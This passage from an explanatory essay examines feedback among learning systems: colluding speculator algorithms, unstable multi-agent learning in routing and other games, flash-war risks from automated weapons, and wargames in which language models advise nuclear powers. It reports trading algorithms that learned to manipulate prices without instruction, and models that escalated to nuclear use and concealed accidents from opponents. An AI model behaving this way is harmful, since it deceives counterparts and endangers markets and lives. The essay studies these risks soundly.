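A simple calculation can separate the speculators' strategy from the amplification it relies on. Suppose news justifies a $10 rise in a share, and trend followers add 50 cents for each dollar of any rise, including the rises they cause. They multiply the initial rise by 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, so the price rises by $20. The $10 overshoot is unintended and would occur without any speculators. If speculators buy enough to add another $5 at the start, the price rises by $30. Their strategy causes the extra $10, half through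 their own purchases and half through the trend followers' response.

The experiments support the same distinction, because the planning algorithms moved prices differently from both the reactive algorithms and speculators who did not collude. Planning therefore caused at least part of the bubble. The speculators also profit from the overshoot at the trend followers' expense. The bubble is still emergent in the sense that the researchers rewarded each algorithm for profit and did not instruct any of them to manipulate prices or cooperate. A branching ratio could not distinguish planning from reaction, because a price change that trend followers react to triggers further changes whether or not anyone planned it.

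Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms are less open to doubt about their real-world relevance than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That only partly addresses the concern, since the algorithms learned their strategy in a market whose trend followers kept being fooled by it. Real trend followers who repeatedly lost money might change their rules or run out of capital, and a larger number of speculators might find it harder to coordinate. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot readily check whether algorithms behave this way in live markets.

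AI agents could also act as the trend followers. The language-model traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* extrapolated from past prices, giving the most weight to recent ones. A speculator who plans ahead would need the rest of the market to form beliefs this way.

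## Do learning systems settle down when they learn against each other?

The planning algorithms reached a trading pattern they could sustain, but other groups of learners may never reach one. When several systems learn at once, each adapts to the others' changing behaviour, whereas a model that retrains on data it has influenced is adapting alone. The systems may settle at a Nash equilibrium, repeat a cycle or move unpredictably, and in some games their moves keep growing.

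### A game in which both players spiral outward

Suppose one player picks a number x, a second picks a number y, and the second pays the first xy. Either number can be negative, and if xy is negative, the first player pays the second instead. The first player gains by matching the sign of y, and the second gains by choosing the opposite sign to x. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

After each round, both players move their numbers in the direction that would have improved their own result. The size of the step depends on the learning rate η:

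x' = x + ηy

y' = y − ηx

If we square both equations and add them, the terms in xy cancel, which leaves

x'² + y'² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). If η is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5 percent per round. The players circle the equilibrium once every 63 rounds and end each circuit 37 percent farther from it. After 139 rounds the distance has doubled, and the payments swing four times as widely.

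The players move outward because each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, and a straight step along the edge of a circle always ends outside it. Smaller steps reduce this error but don't remove it. At a learning rate of 0.01, a lap takes 628 rounds and adds 3 percent to the distance from the equilibrium. If the learning rate falls over time, as 1/t in round t, the distance keeps growing but stays below double its starting value.

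### Two roads and a growing number of drivers

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, studied a more practical problem in which N drivers choose between two roads every day. The delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. If a share x takes the first road, the delays are αNx and βN(1 − x), in units where α + β = 1. The delays are equal when x = β. This share, which they call b, is the equilibrium, and it also gives the lowest total delay.

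The drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning method. Each day they multiply their probability of taking a road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, then rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. The new share is

x' = x / [x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))]

where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)), or roughly Nε when the learning rate ε is small. The rule is simpler in terms of log-odds:

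ln[x'/(1 − x')] = ln[x/(1 − x)] − a(x − b)

Near b, a small change in x changes the log-odds by 1/[b(1 − b)] times as much. Each day therefore multiplies a small deviation from b by 1 − ab(1 − b). This is the room-temperature controller again, with a gain of ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium is stable only if

ab(1 − b) < 2

For two equally good roads, b is 0.5, and a must be below 8 for the split of drivers to settle. Suppose 60 percent of drivers start on the first road. If a is 6, that road's share over the next five days is 45, 52, 49, 51 and 50 percent. If a is 12, its share is 31, 81, 9, 93 and 7 percent, and it then keeps alternating between 93 and 7 percent.

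Since a grows with the number of drivers, extra traffic can make an unchanged rule unstable. The table uses a learning rate of 0.001, and its values follow from the condition for a two-day cycle, 2 ln[x/(1 − x)] = a(x − 0.5).

| Drivers | a | Long-run share on the first road | Total delay relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 22% and 78% on alternate days | 1.30 |
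| 10,000 | 10 | 14% and 86% | 1.50 |
| 12,000 | 12 | 7% and 93% | 1.74 |
| 16,000 | 16 | 2% and 98% | 1.92 |

Extra drivers matter here because delay depends on the number of cars. If the city widened both roads in proportion to traffic, delay would depend only on the share of drivers on each road, and a would stay the same.

### Averages that hide the swings

The average share on the first road still converges to b, however large a is. Summing the log-odds equation over T days shows that the total change in the log-odds is −a times the sum of the daily deviations from b. Chotibut and colleagues prove that in the unstable range the share ends up within fixed limits, which are 6.9 and 93.1 percent for equal roads when a is 12. The log-odds therefore stay bounded, so the average deviation must shrink to zero as T grows.

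A city that looked only at monthly averages would see drivers divided evenly between two roads with equal delays, even if nearly everyone was crowding onto the same road each day. The total delay depends on how widely the share varies, and relative to the optimum it is

1 + variance / [b(1 − b)]

When a is 12, the learners' average delay is 74 percent above the optimum. A driver who always took the same road would have about 42 percent less delay than the learners.

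The problem gets worse when delay rises more steeply with traffic. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) consider two identical roads whose delay grows as the p-th power of traffic. As a increases, the total delay approaches 2^p times the optimum. With p = 4, this limit is 16 times the optimum, and doubling the number of drivers also multiplies a by 16. They acknowledge that some learning rate would make the drivers settle quickly, but to choose it the drivers would have to know the total traffic and the exact delay formula.

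If one road is better than the other, the behaviour becomes chaotic once a is large enough. For b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a passes about 9.5. In simulations by Chotibut and colleagues, increasing a further produced a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle and then chaos. They proved that the system has Li–Yorke chaos, which means there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep approaching each other and separating again. This can be true even when almost every starting point leads to a simple cycle, so the proof alone does not show that a typical path looks chaotic.

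A falling learning rate doesn't necessarily prevent chaos. If the rate falls as 1/√n by day n, traffic that grows in proportion to √n can keep *a* in the chaotic range forever. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) prove that chaos also persists in large populations if drivers learn faster when the two roads have performed about equally well and slower when one has been clearly better. The log-odds equation suggests why this rule doesn't help. Drivers who swing between the roads make them perform equally well on average, which raises the learning rate towards its maximum.

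The model assumes that everyone reconsiders at once. If a random half of the drivers adjusted each day, the gain at a = 12 would fall from 3 to 1.5, and an even split would be stable. There is little evidence from outside the theory. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. But the researchers who ran the simulations mainly blamed slow stabilisation, which is a different problem from overshooting.

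### Games with many moves or many players

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer had already shown that two learners can behave chaotically in rock-paper-scissors. They used a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, so oversized steps did not cause the chaos.

To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves per player and payoffs that stayed fixed throughout each game. The players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a model economists have fitted to people's behaviour in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every move. After each round, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α and adds the average payoff the move would have earned against the other player's current strategy. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to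 e^(β × score). A high α means players forget quickly, and a high β means they respond strongly to small differences in score.

The players usually settled when they forgot quickly and one's gain was the other's loss. They tended to cycle or behave chaotically when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated or only moderately opposed. In the most complex cases, a move could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The players' total payoff changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as volatility does in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suggest that the same mechanism might operate in markets, but the resemblance is weak evidence because trades that trigger other trades also come in bursts.

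Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. For games with very many moves and unrelated payoffs, they calculated that play settles at a unique point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. If β is 0.05, two players must forget at least 8 percent of their old scores each round, and ten players must forget 25 percent. When payoffs are opposed, the unstable range also grows with roughly the square root of the number of players. When players have common interests and long memories, they do settle, but at one of several points.

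The formula assumes that players can choose among an unlimited number of moves. Because of computing limits, Sanders and colleagues could simulate five players with only four moves each, and the predicted boundary was less accurate in those simulations than in ones with two players and 50 moves.

The more serious objection is that real games don't have random payoffs. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) examined which features of a game prevent learners from settling. With two players and two moves each, learners fail to settle mainly when they learn fast and their best responses form a cycle. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one player would prefer to switch, so fast learners keep switching in response to each other.

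Only 2 of the 16 possible orderings of the payoffs contain such a cycle. Cycles therefore occur in one game in eight if the payoffs are random and unrelated, but in one in three if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Fast learners settle quickly in the other games, which include those where the players want to coordinate and those where eliminating inferior moves leaves only one outcome.

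Learning systems can settle down and still play badly. Pangallo and colleagues note that players who forget quickly or hardly respond to payoffs end up choosing almost at random, possibly far from any Nash equilibrium. Making learners more forgetful can therefore stabilise them by making them worse at the game.

### Can any learning rule always reach equilibrium?

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled learning rule can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may respond to its own payoffs and everyone's current strategy, but not to the other players' payoffs. This restriction is realistic for systems built by different companies, which can see what a rival does more easily than what the rival is rewarded for.

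One of their proofs uses three players with two moves each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, all three play each move half the time.

Suppose players 2 and 3 choose each of their two moves with probability one half, and player 1's probability is slightly different. Player 1 is indifferent, because player 2 is equally likely to make either move. In a game with slightly different payoffs for player 3, this position would be the equilibrium, and player 1 would have to stay there. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay there in the original game. The same holds for the other two players, so none of them can correct its own deviation directly.

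Small deviations by the players from equilibrium combine into three patterns whose growth rates add up to zero. A stable equilibrium requires every rate to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

The result applies to smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on current strategies. Uncoupled rules still converge in some important types of game, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In a potential game, a single function measures every player's gain from changing its move. The two-road game is a potential game, so the drivers' swings come from large simultaneous steps, not from ignorance of each other's payoffs.

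Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games certain learning rules cannot always lead players to equilibrium, even if the players know every payoff. They used a two-player game whose equilibria form a closed ring. Their theorem covers deterministic rules that stay put at every equilibrium, make steady progress from everywhere else and treat all points on the ring as equally close to the goal. Such a rule would have to shrink the whole space of strategies onto the ring without tearing it, which is impossible because the ring has a hole and the space does not.

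Tiny changes in the payoffs would break the ring, so such games are very rare. For games without this kind of coincidence, Milionis and colleagues give a simple rule that always works: pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players must find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that in every game.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) study this obstacle in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They describe two families of rules that converge in every game without such coincidences. They prove that if players could always calculate the next step quickly for these rules, other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard would also have fast solutions. They conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge has this weakness, and give reasons why the usual methods are unlikely to prove it. These results concern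 rules that must work in every game, so they do not imply that systems in a particular market or network will fail to settle.

### Low regret without stability

Designers often judge a learning method by its regret, which measures how much better it would have done by always playing the single best move. Swap regret is a stricter measure of what the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one move with another, such as turning left whenever it had turned right. If every player's average swap regret falls to zero, their combined play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain from such a replacement.

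Piliouras and colleagues give an example in which six players with two moves each behave chaotically. Swap regret falls at the best possible rate, and each player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies themselves never settle.

This chaos appears only if the players start in matching pairs, which has zero probability if their starting strategies are random. In simulations with slight differences between the pairs, the players still did not settle. They moved into one of several cycles, and tiny changes in the starting point determined which. The example shows that a low-regret guarantee cannot replace examining how behaviour changes from round to round, though it does not suggest that such chaos is common.

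### Rules that restore convergence

Several modifications can make learners settle. In the game with payoff xy, suppose both players count the latest slope twice and subtract the previous one:

x' = x + 2ηy − η(previous y)

y' = y − 2ηx + η(previous x)

This "optimistic" rule is a crude forecast of the other player's next move. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 0.5 percent per round, whereas it grew by about the same amount under the original rule. If the players keep the original rule but take turns, with the second responding to the first's new number, the distance stops growing but does not shrink to zero.

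Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study a broader family of rules that keep extra information, such as forecasts or past payoffs. They prove that for almost any game with an equilibrium in which every player randomizes over all its moves, some uncoupled rule in this family converges from nearby starting points. An earlier rule of this type converges even in the example that Hart and Mas-Colell used. But no single rule works for every game, because they construct pairs of games in which any rule that learns the fully mixed equilibrium of one cannot learn that of the other. Some equilibria can also be learned only by a rule whose internal forecasts are unstable on their own, so it may fail to learn the best response to opponents who have stopped changing.

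Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players can also find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some of the past. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, remembering two rounds is enough. The players are guaranteed to succeed eventually, but Milionis and colleagues note that a crude random search can take exponentially long.

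In routing, a small change to the learning formula can determine whether the learners settle down. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two common versions of multiplicative weights. One multiplies a road's probability by (1 − ε)^cost, as in the two-road example, and the other by 1 − ε × cost. The two are almost identical when ε is small, but the second converges in every congestion game with a finite number of players.

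The second version limits how fast the drivers can learn. Since a probability can't be negative, ε × cost must stay below 1 even in the heaviest possible traffic, so more drivers require a lower learning rate. With two identical roads, the highest rate allowed gives a gain of just under 1, which is too low for the drivers to overshoot. But to apply the limit, someone must know the worst possible congestion in advance.

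### When does instability become escalation?

Learners that fail to settle aren't necessarily escalating. The share of drivers on a road can't exceed 100 percent, and the players in Galla and Farmer's games only change probabilities, which have the same limit. The 12,000 drivers' behaviour remains wasteful and unstable, but their every-other-day swings stop growing after the first few days.

| Game | Limit on actions | What learners do | Does intensity climb? |
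|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal roads, a = 12 | Shares from 0 to 100% | Alternate between roads | Only for the first few days |
| Payoff xy | None | Spiral outward | Yes, without limit |
| Payoff xy | Numbers from −1 to 1 | Spiral, then circle near the edge | Until they reach the edge |
| Matching double the other's move | Maximum size of 1 | Double, then stay near the edge | Until they approach the edge |
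| Race for trading speed | One upgrade per technology | Settle on upgrading | With each new technology |

The game with payoff xy shows how much the available actions matter. With η = 0.1 and no limit on the two numbers, the spiral never stops growing. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, a spiral that starts at a distance of 0.01 takes about 926 rounds to reach a distance of 1. After 100 rounds, the swings are only 64 percent larger than at the start, so someone who tested the system for that long could easily mistake the spiral for harmless cycling. Prices, trade sizes and military budgets have no natural maximum like 100 percent, so in practice the limit may be what somebody can afford.

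Some payoffs make players escalate before they cycle. In Matching Pennies, one player gains by matching and the other by differing, so neither gains from a larger move. Hart and Mas-Colell's other example rewards each player for matching double the other's move, as long as the moves are small. If the players respond in turn, a move of 0.01 leads to moves of 0.02, 0.04 and so on, reaching 0.64 after six responses. Each response doubles the move, so the loop gain is 4 per round trip. Moves can't exceed a size of 1, so the players end up near that limit. They then cycle, because each best response also turns the direction of the move by 45 degrees.

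Learners can also escalate each other when they do settle down. In the race for trading speed, learners would quickly reach the only equilibrium, in which both firms upgrade. If a faster technology arrives every year and the firms face the same choice again, spending rises every year. A test for stable learning would not detect this escalation, because the firms settle each time.

A cycle that stays within fixed limits can still start an escalation in another system. With an even split, each of the two roads carries 6,000 of the 12,000 drivers, but at the peak of the cycle one carries about 11,150. If a bridge on that road closes automatically above 11,000, all the drivers have to use the other road the next day, and a similar bridge there would close too. The average load on each road before the first closure would have been 6,000, so the risk would have been visible only in the peaks.

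## Could automated weapons or AI advisers escalate a crisis?

A short exchange of fire between automated weapons could draw two governments into a larger conflict. Writers on military technology call the extreme case a "flash war", after the 2010 Flash Crash. No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from accidents with existing weapons, comparisons with markets, and wargames, including some played entirely by AI models.

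### The flash-war argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Opposing automated weapons react to each other.
2. They react faster than commanders can follow.
3. Neither side can test in advance how the two systems will behave together.
4. Nobody has the authority to halt both sides.

If all four hold, a malfunction or a misreading could grow into fighting that no government ordered.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre draws these premises largely from the Flash Crash. Competing traders keep their algorithms secret, and armies have an extra reason to do so, because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer make a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a crisis. Either might misidentify a glint of sunlight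 as the flame of a missile, and a swarm that delays firing to confirm an attack could be destroyed first.

Existing weapons have already produced the first step of such a loop. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In the first case, the system misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile and the operator approved the shot. A day later, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died in that exchange and it went no further, but the radar and the jet were on the same side. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, because no operator would have been there to stop it.

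Automated cyber defences could also escalate a crisis. In *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Defense One, 2015), Velez-Green imagines two countries whose network defences automatically trace an intrusion and attack its source. Country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's defences attack A's computers, A's defences strike back, and the cycle repeats. As the attacks multiply, they may cross a preset limit that allows the defences to strike additional networks.

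If each counterattack provokes an average of 1.3 further counterattacks and each step takes ten seconds, then after five minutes, or 30 steps, there are about 2,600 times as many attacks per step as at the start, provided there are enough computers left to attack. The people in charge also have a reason not to intervene, since the country that stops first leaves itself open to the other. Both countries would prefer a joint halt, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

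Velez-Green acknowledges that automatic retaliation was not US policy and would be extremely difficult. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so a real retaliatory loop might hit bystanders or stop because the defences could not find a target.

### Spirals and the fear of surprise attack

Political scientists described such loops between people long before anyone could automate them. In the spiral model, which Robert Jervis set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), one state arms for defence, and its rival sees a threat and arms in turn. Each government knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other side knows it too, so it takes the other's response as proof of aggression. Richardson's equations describe the same loop but do not include this misreading.

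Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and restraint encourages it to attack. Firmness makes a spiral worse but can stop an aggressor, and a government in a crisis may not know which situation it is in. The flash-war argument assumes a spiral, in which neither side wants to fight.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described why someone might shoot first even when nobody wants to shoot. An armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may fire for fear that the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The game has the same structure as the one in which two financial institutions decide whether to run. With the same numbers as in that game, two equally fast sides should each strike once they think the other is more than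 18 percent likely to.

A crisis can push both sides over that threshold even when the evidence stays the same. A warning system might detect 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm one night in a thousand. On a calm night, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, an alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real, so it is better to wait. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm has a 50 percent chance of being real, which favours striking. The other side can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to strike first, which raises the chance of an attack again.

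On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre points out that telephoning Washington might not have settled the matter, since a government that had launched missiles would also deny it. Petrov relied on knowledge that was not part of the alarm, while a machine programmed to retaliate after every alarm would have launched missiles.

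### Where the market comparison breaks down

Scharre notes that an exchange can pause trading for everyone, but in war there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". Other differences between war and markets, however, make a flash war less likely.

A trading program can sell again within milliseconds, while most weapons take time to reach their targets. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour needs almost seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so commanders would have several minutes for each step of the loop. They would have only seconds if two drone swarms were a few hundred metres apart, and possibly less if two network defences were reacting to each other. A flash war is therefore most plausible at close range and in cyberspace.

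An automated exchange of fire also ends when the weapons run out. If two batteries have 16 missiles each and answer every shot with an average of 1.5, both are empty by their fourth salvo. But 32 missiles are enough to start a war, and the two governments can still escalate the crisis more slowly after the automated exchange ends.

How strongly each side's automated systems amplify the other's actions depends on what states automate. A defence that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the other side little new to retaliate against, but one that also fires at the launch site gives it much more. CNAS's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) reported that the need for speed had already led at least 30 countries to deploy defensive systems with human-supervised autonomy. None of these systems is known to have started a war, which is mildly reassuring, but few of them have faced each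 other in a crisis.

States may also loosen their limits on autonomy during a crisis, when those limits matter most. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on a wargame with automated forces run by RAND, an American research institute. The human players chose how much autonomy to give their forces and used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game whose designers had to decide how the machines would behave, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

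### AI advisers and Payne's tournament

AI models could also affect a crisis by advising the people in charge. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). But militaries already use AI to support decisions, Axios reports in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

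An adviser's effect depends on how closely leaders follow its advice. If advisers on both sides recommend responses 1.5 times as large as the other side's last move, and leaders follow them fully, the loop gain is 2.25 and the dispute escalates. If each leader carries out only 60 percent of the recommended response, the gain is 0.81 and the dispute dies down. Leaders may not discount the advice that much. After the Patriot accidents, an internal US Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

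Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early wargame between AI models. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Stanford HAI's summary of that work, reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer game. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented superpowers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 but a much larger army. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

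On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so each could react only to earlier turns. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see: 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that chose the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game.

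The game also included random accidents, in which any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of rising by one to three steps. Only the side responsible was informed that the increase was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever disclosed an accident to its opponent, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. This resembles the misreading in Jervis's model, although the rules gave opponents no reliable way to distinguish accidents from deliberate escalation.

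Strategic nuclear war, the highest level, was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action (725 or 950) and an accident raised that action to the highest level.

### Threats and concessions

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of actions at the nuclear level and 18 percent of actions at 450 or above. They did so after 27 percent (77 of 285) of explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

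Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The count of conditional threats does not fully support this, because the other 208 cases include opponents who stayed at the same level. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the result mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether threats made matters worse or had little effect.

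Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Models otherwise de-escalated only by using less force.

The rules partly explain this, since a side that chose a less escalatory action than its opponent usually lost territory. The scenarios added to the pressure to escalate. One included a warning that the opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive, which put the fear Schelling described into the instructions. Even so, the models responded differently. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched a strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, treated the intelligence as doubtful and first returned its forces to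 their original positions. Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won.

### Did the models use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games?

Reports disagree about what Payne's best-known figure, 95%, measures. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one tactical nuclear weapon exploded in 20 of the 21 games. A press release from Payne's university, King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline but quotes Payne applying it to the use of nuclear weapons.

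Payne's paper gives both figures, and its results by model show where they come from. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers of sides.

| Highest action reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | All 42 sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or above (nuclear signalling) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| 450 or above ("tactical use") | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 |
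| 850 or above ("strategic threat") | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every side but one reached 125, so at least one side signalled in every game, and both did in 20 of 21 (95 percent). At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, which is the other 95 percent figure. The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which never went above 125.

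But a side could pass 450 without using a nuclear weapon, because the actions at 850 and 950 are a threat against major cities and a final warning. Payne appears to count three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If so, threats alone account for at most three of the 20 games, and the models used nuclear weapons in 17 to 20 games, or 81 to 95 percent of all games. Tom's Hardware may therefore have slightly overstated the result.

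### Nuclear decisions without a live opponent

Models choose to use nuclear weapons much less often when they answer single questions. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark gave eight models 76 expert-written escalation scenarios, varying which real country made the decision. The models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every question five times.

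The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of responses, but that option was nearly always a threat. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. No human experts answered the same questions, so it isn't clear whether these rates are high. The list of options also left out conditional offers and requests for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses.

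Each model's answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. In a real crisis, this random variation could start an escalation, just as accidents could in Payne's game. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

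How often models chose a nuclear option depended more on the country they were advising than on added descriptions of the threat. On average, they chose one in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only some models, by 8 percentage points at most. Some differences between countries may reflect their real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

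The difference between these results and Payne's is smaller than it looks, because a whole game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include nuclear use, even if the players ignored each other. That is still well below the 81 percent in Payne's games, so something else must have raised the rate.

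A scenario can also lead models to use nuclear weapons far more often even when no opponent reacts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a fixed history of nine rounds and asked each to choose the final move. The models advised the only side with nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 chose to launch in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language.

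Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In a further test of the winning scenario, where every prompt specified the language of reasoning, Claude was given an English prompt and launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or the loss of life, although the prompt mentioned neither. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, mostly because they launched in almost every run.

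GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of the benchmark responses but launched almost every time in Touchent's game. In Payne's game, it reached 450 on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. A model's willingness to escalate evidently depends heavily on the situation it faces.

### Feedback or a taste for escalation?

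Two models that are both prone to making nuclear threats will make them even if neither responds to the other's actions. High levels of violence in a wargame therefore do not prove that feedback between the models caused the violence.

One rival explanation is the models' training. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note that classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, while writing on de-escalation is relatively sparse. States also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

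Another possible explanation is the rules of the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states led by AI players, who could set their own goals and make any move they liked. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

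Payne's results suggest that both the rules and the models matter, but they give only weak evidence of feedback. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without escalating above 125. Against Claude, which reached 575, GPT-5.2 never went above 250. GPT-5.2 may have reacted a little to a more aggressive opponent, but Claude kept escalating even though GPT-5.2 hardly responded. Claude's own strategy and the scoring rule explain its escalation better than feedback between the two models does.

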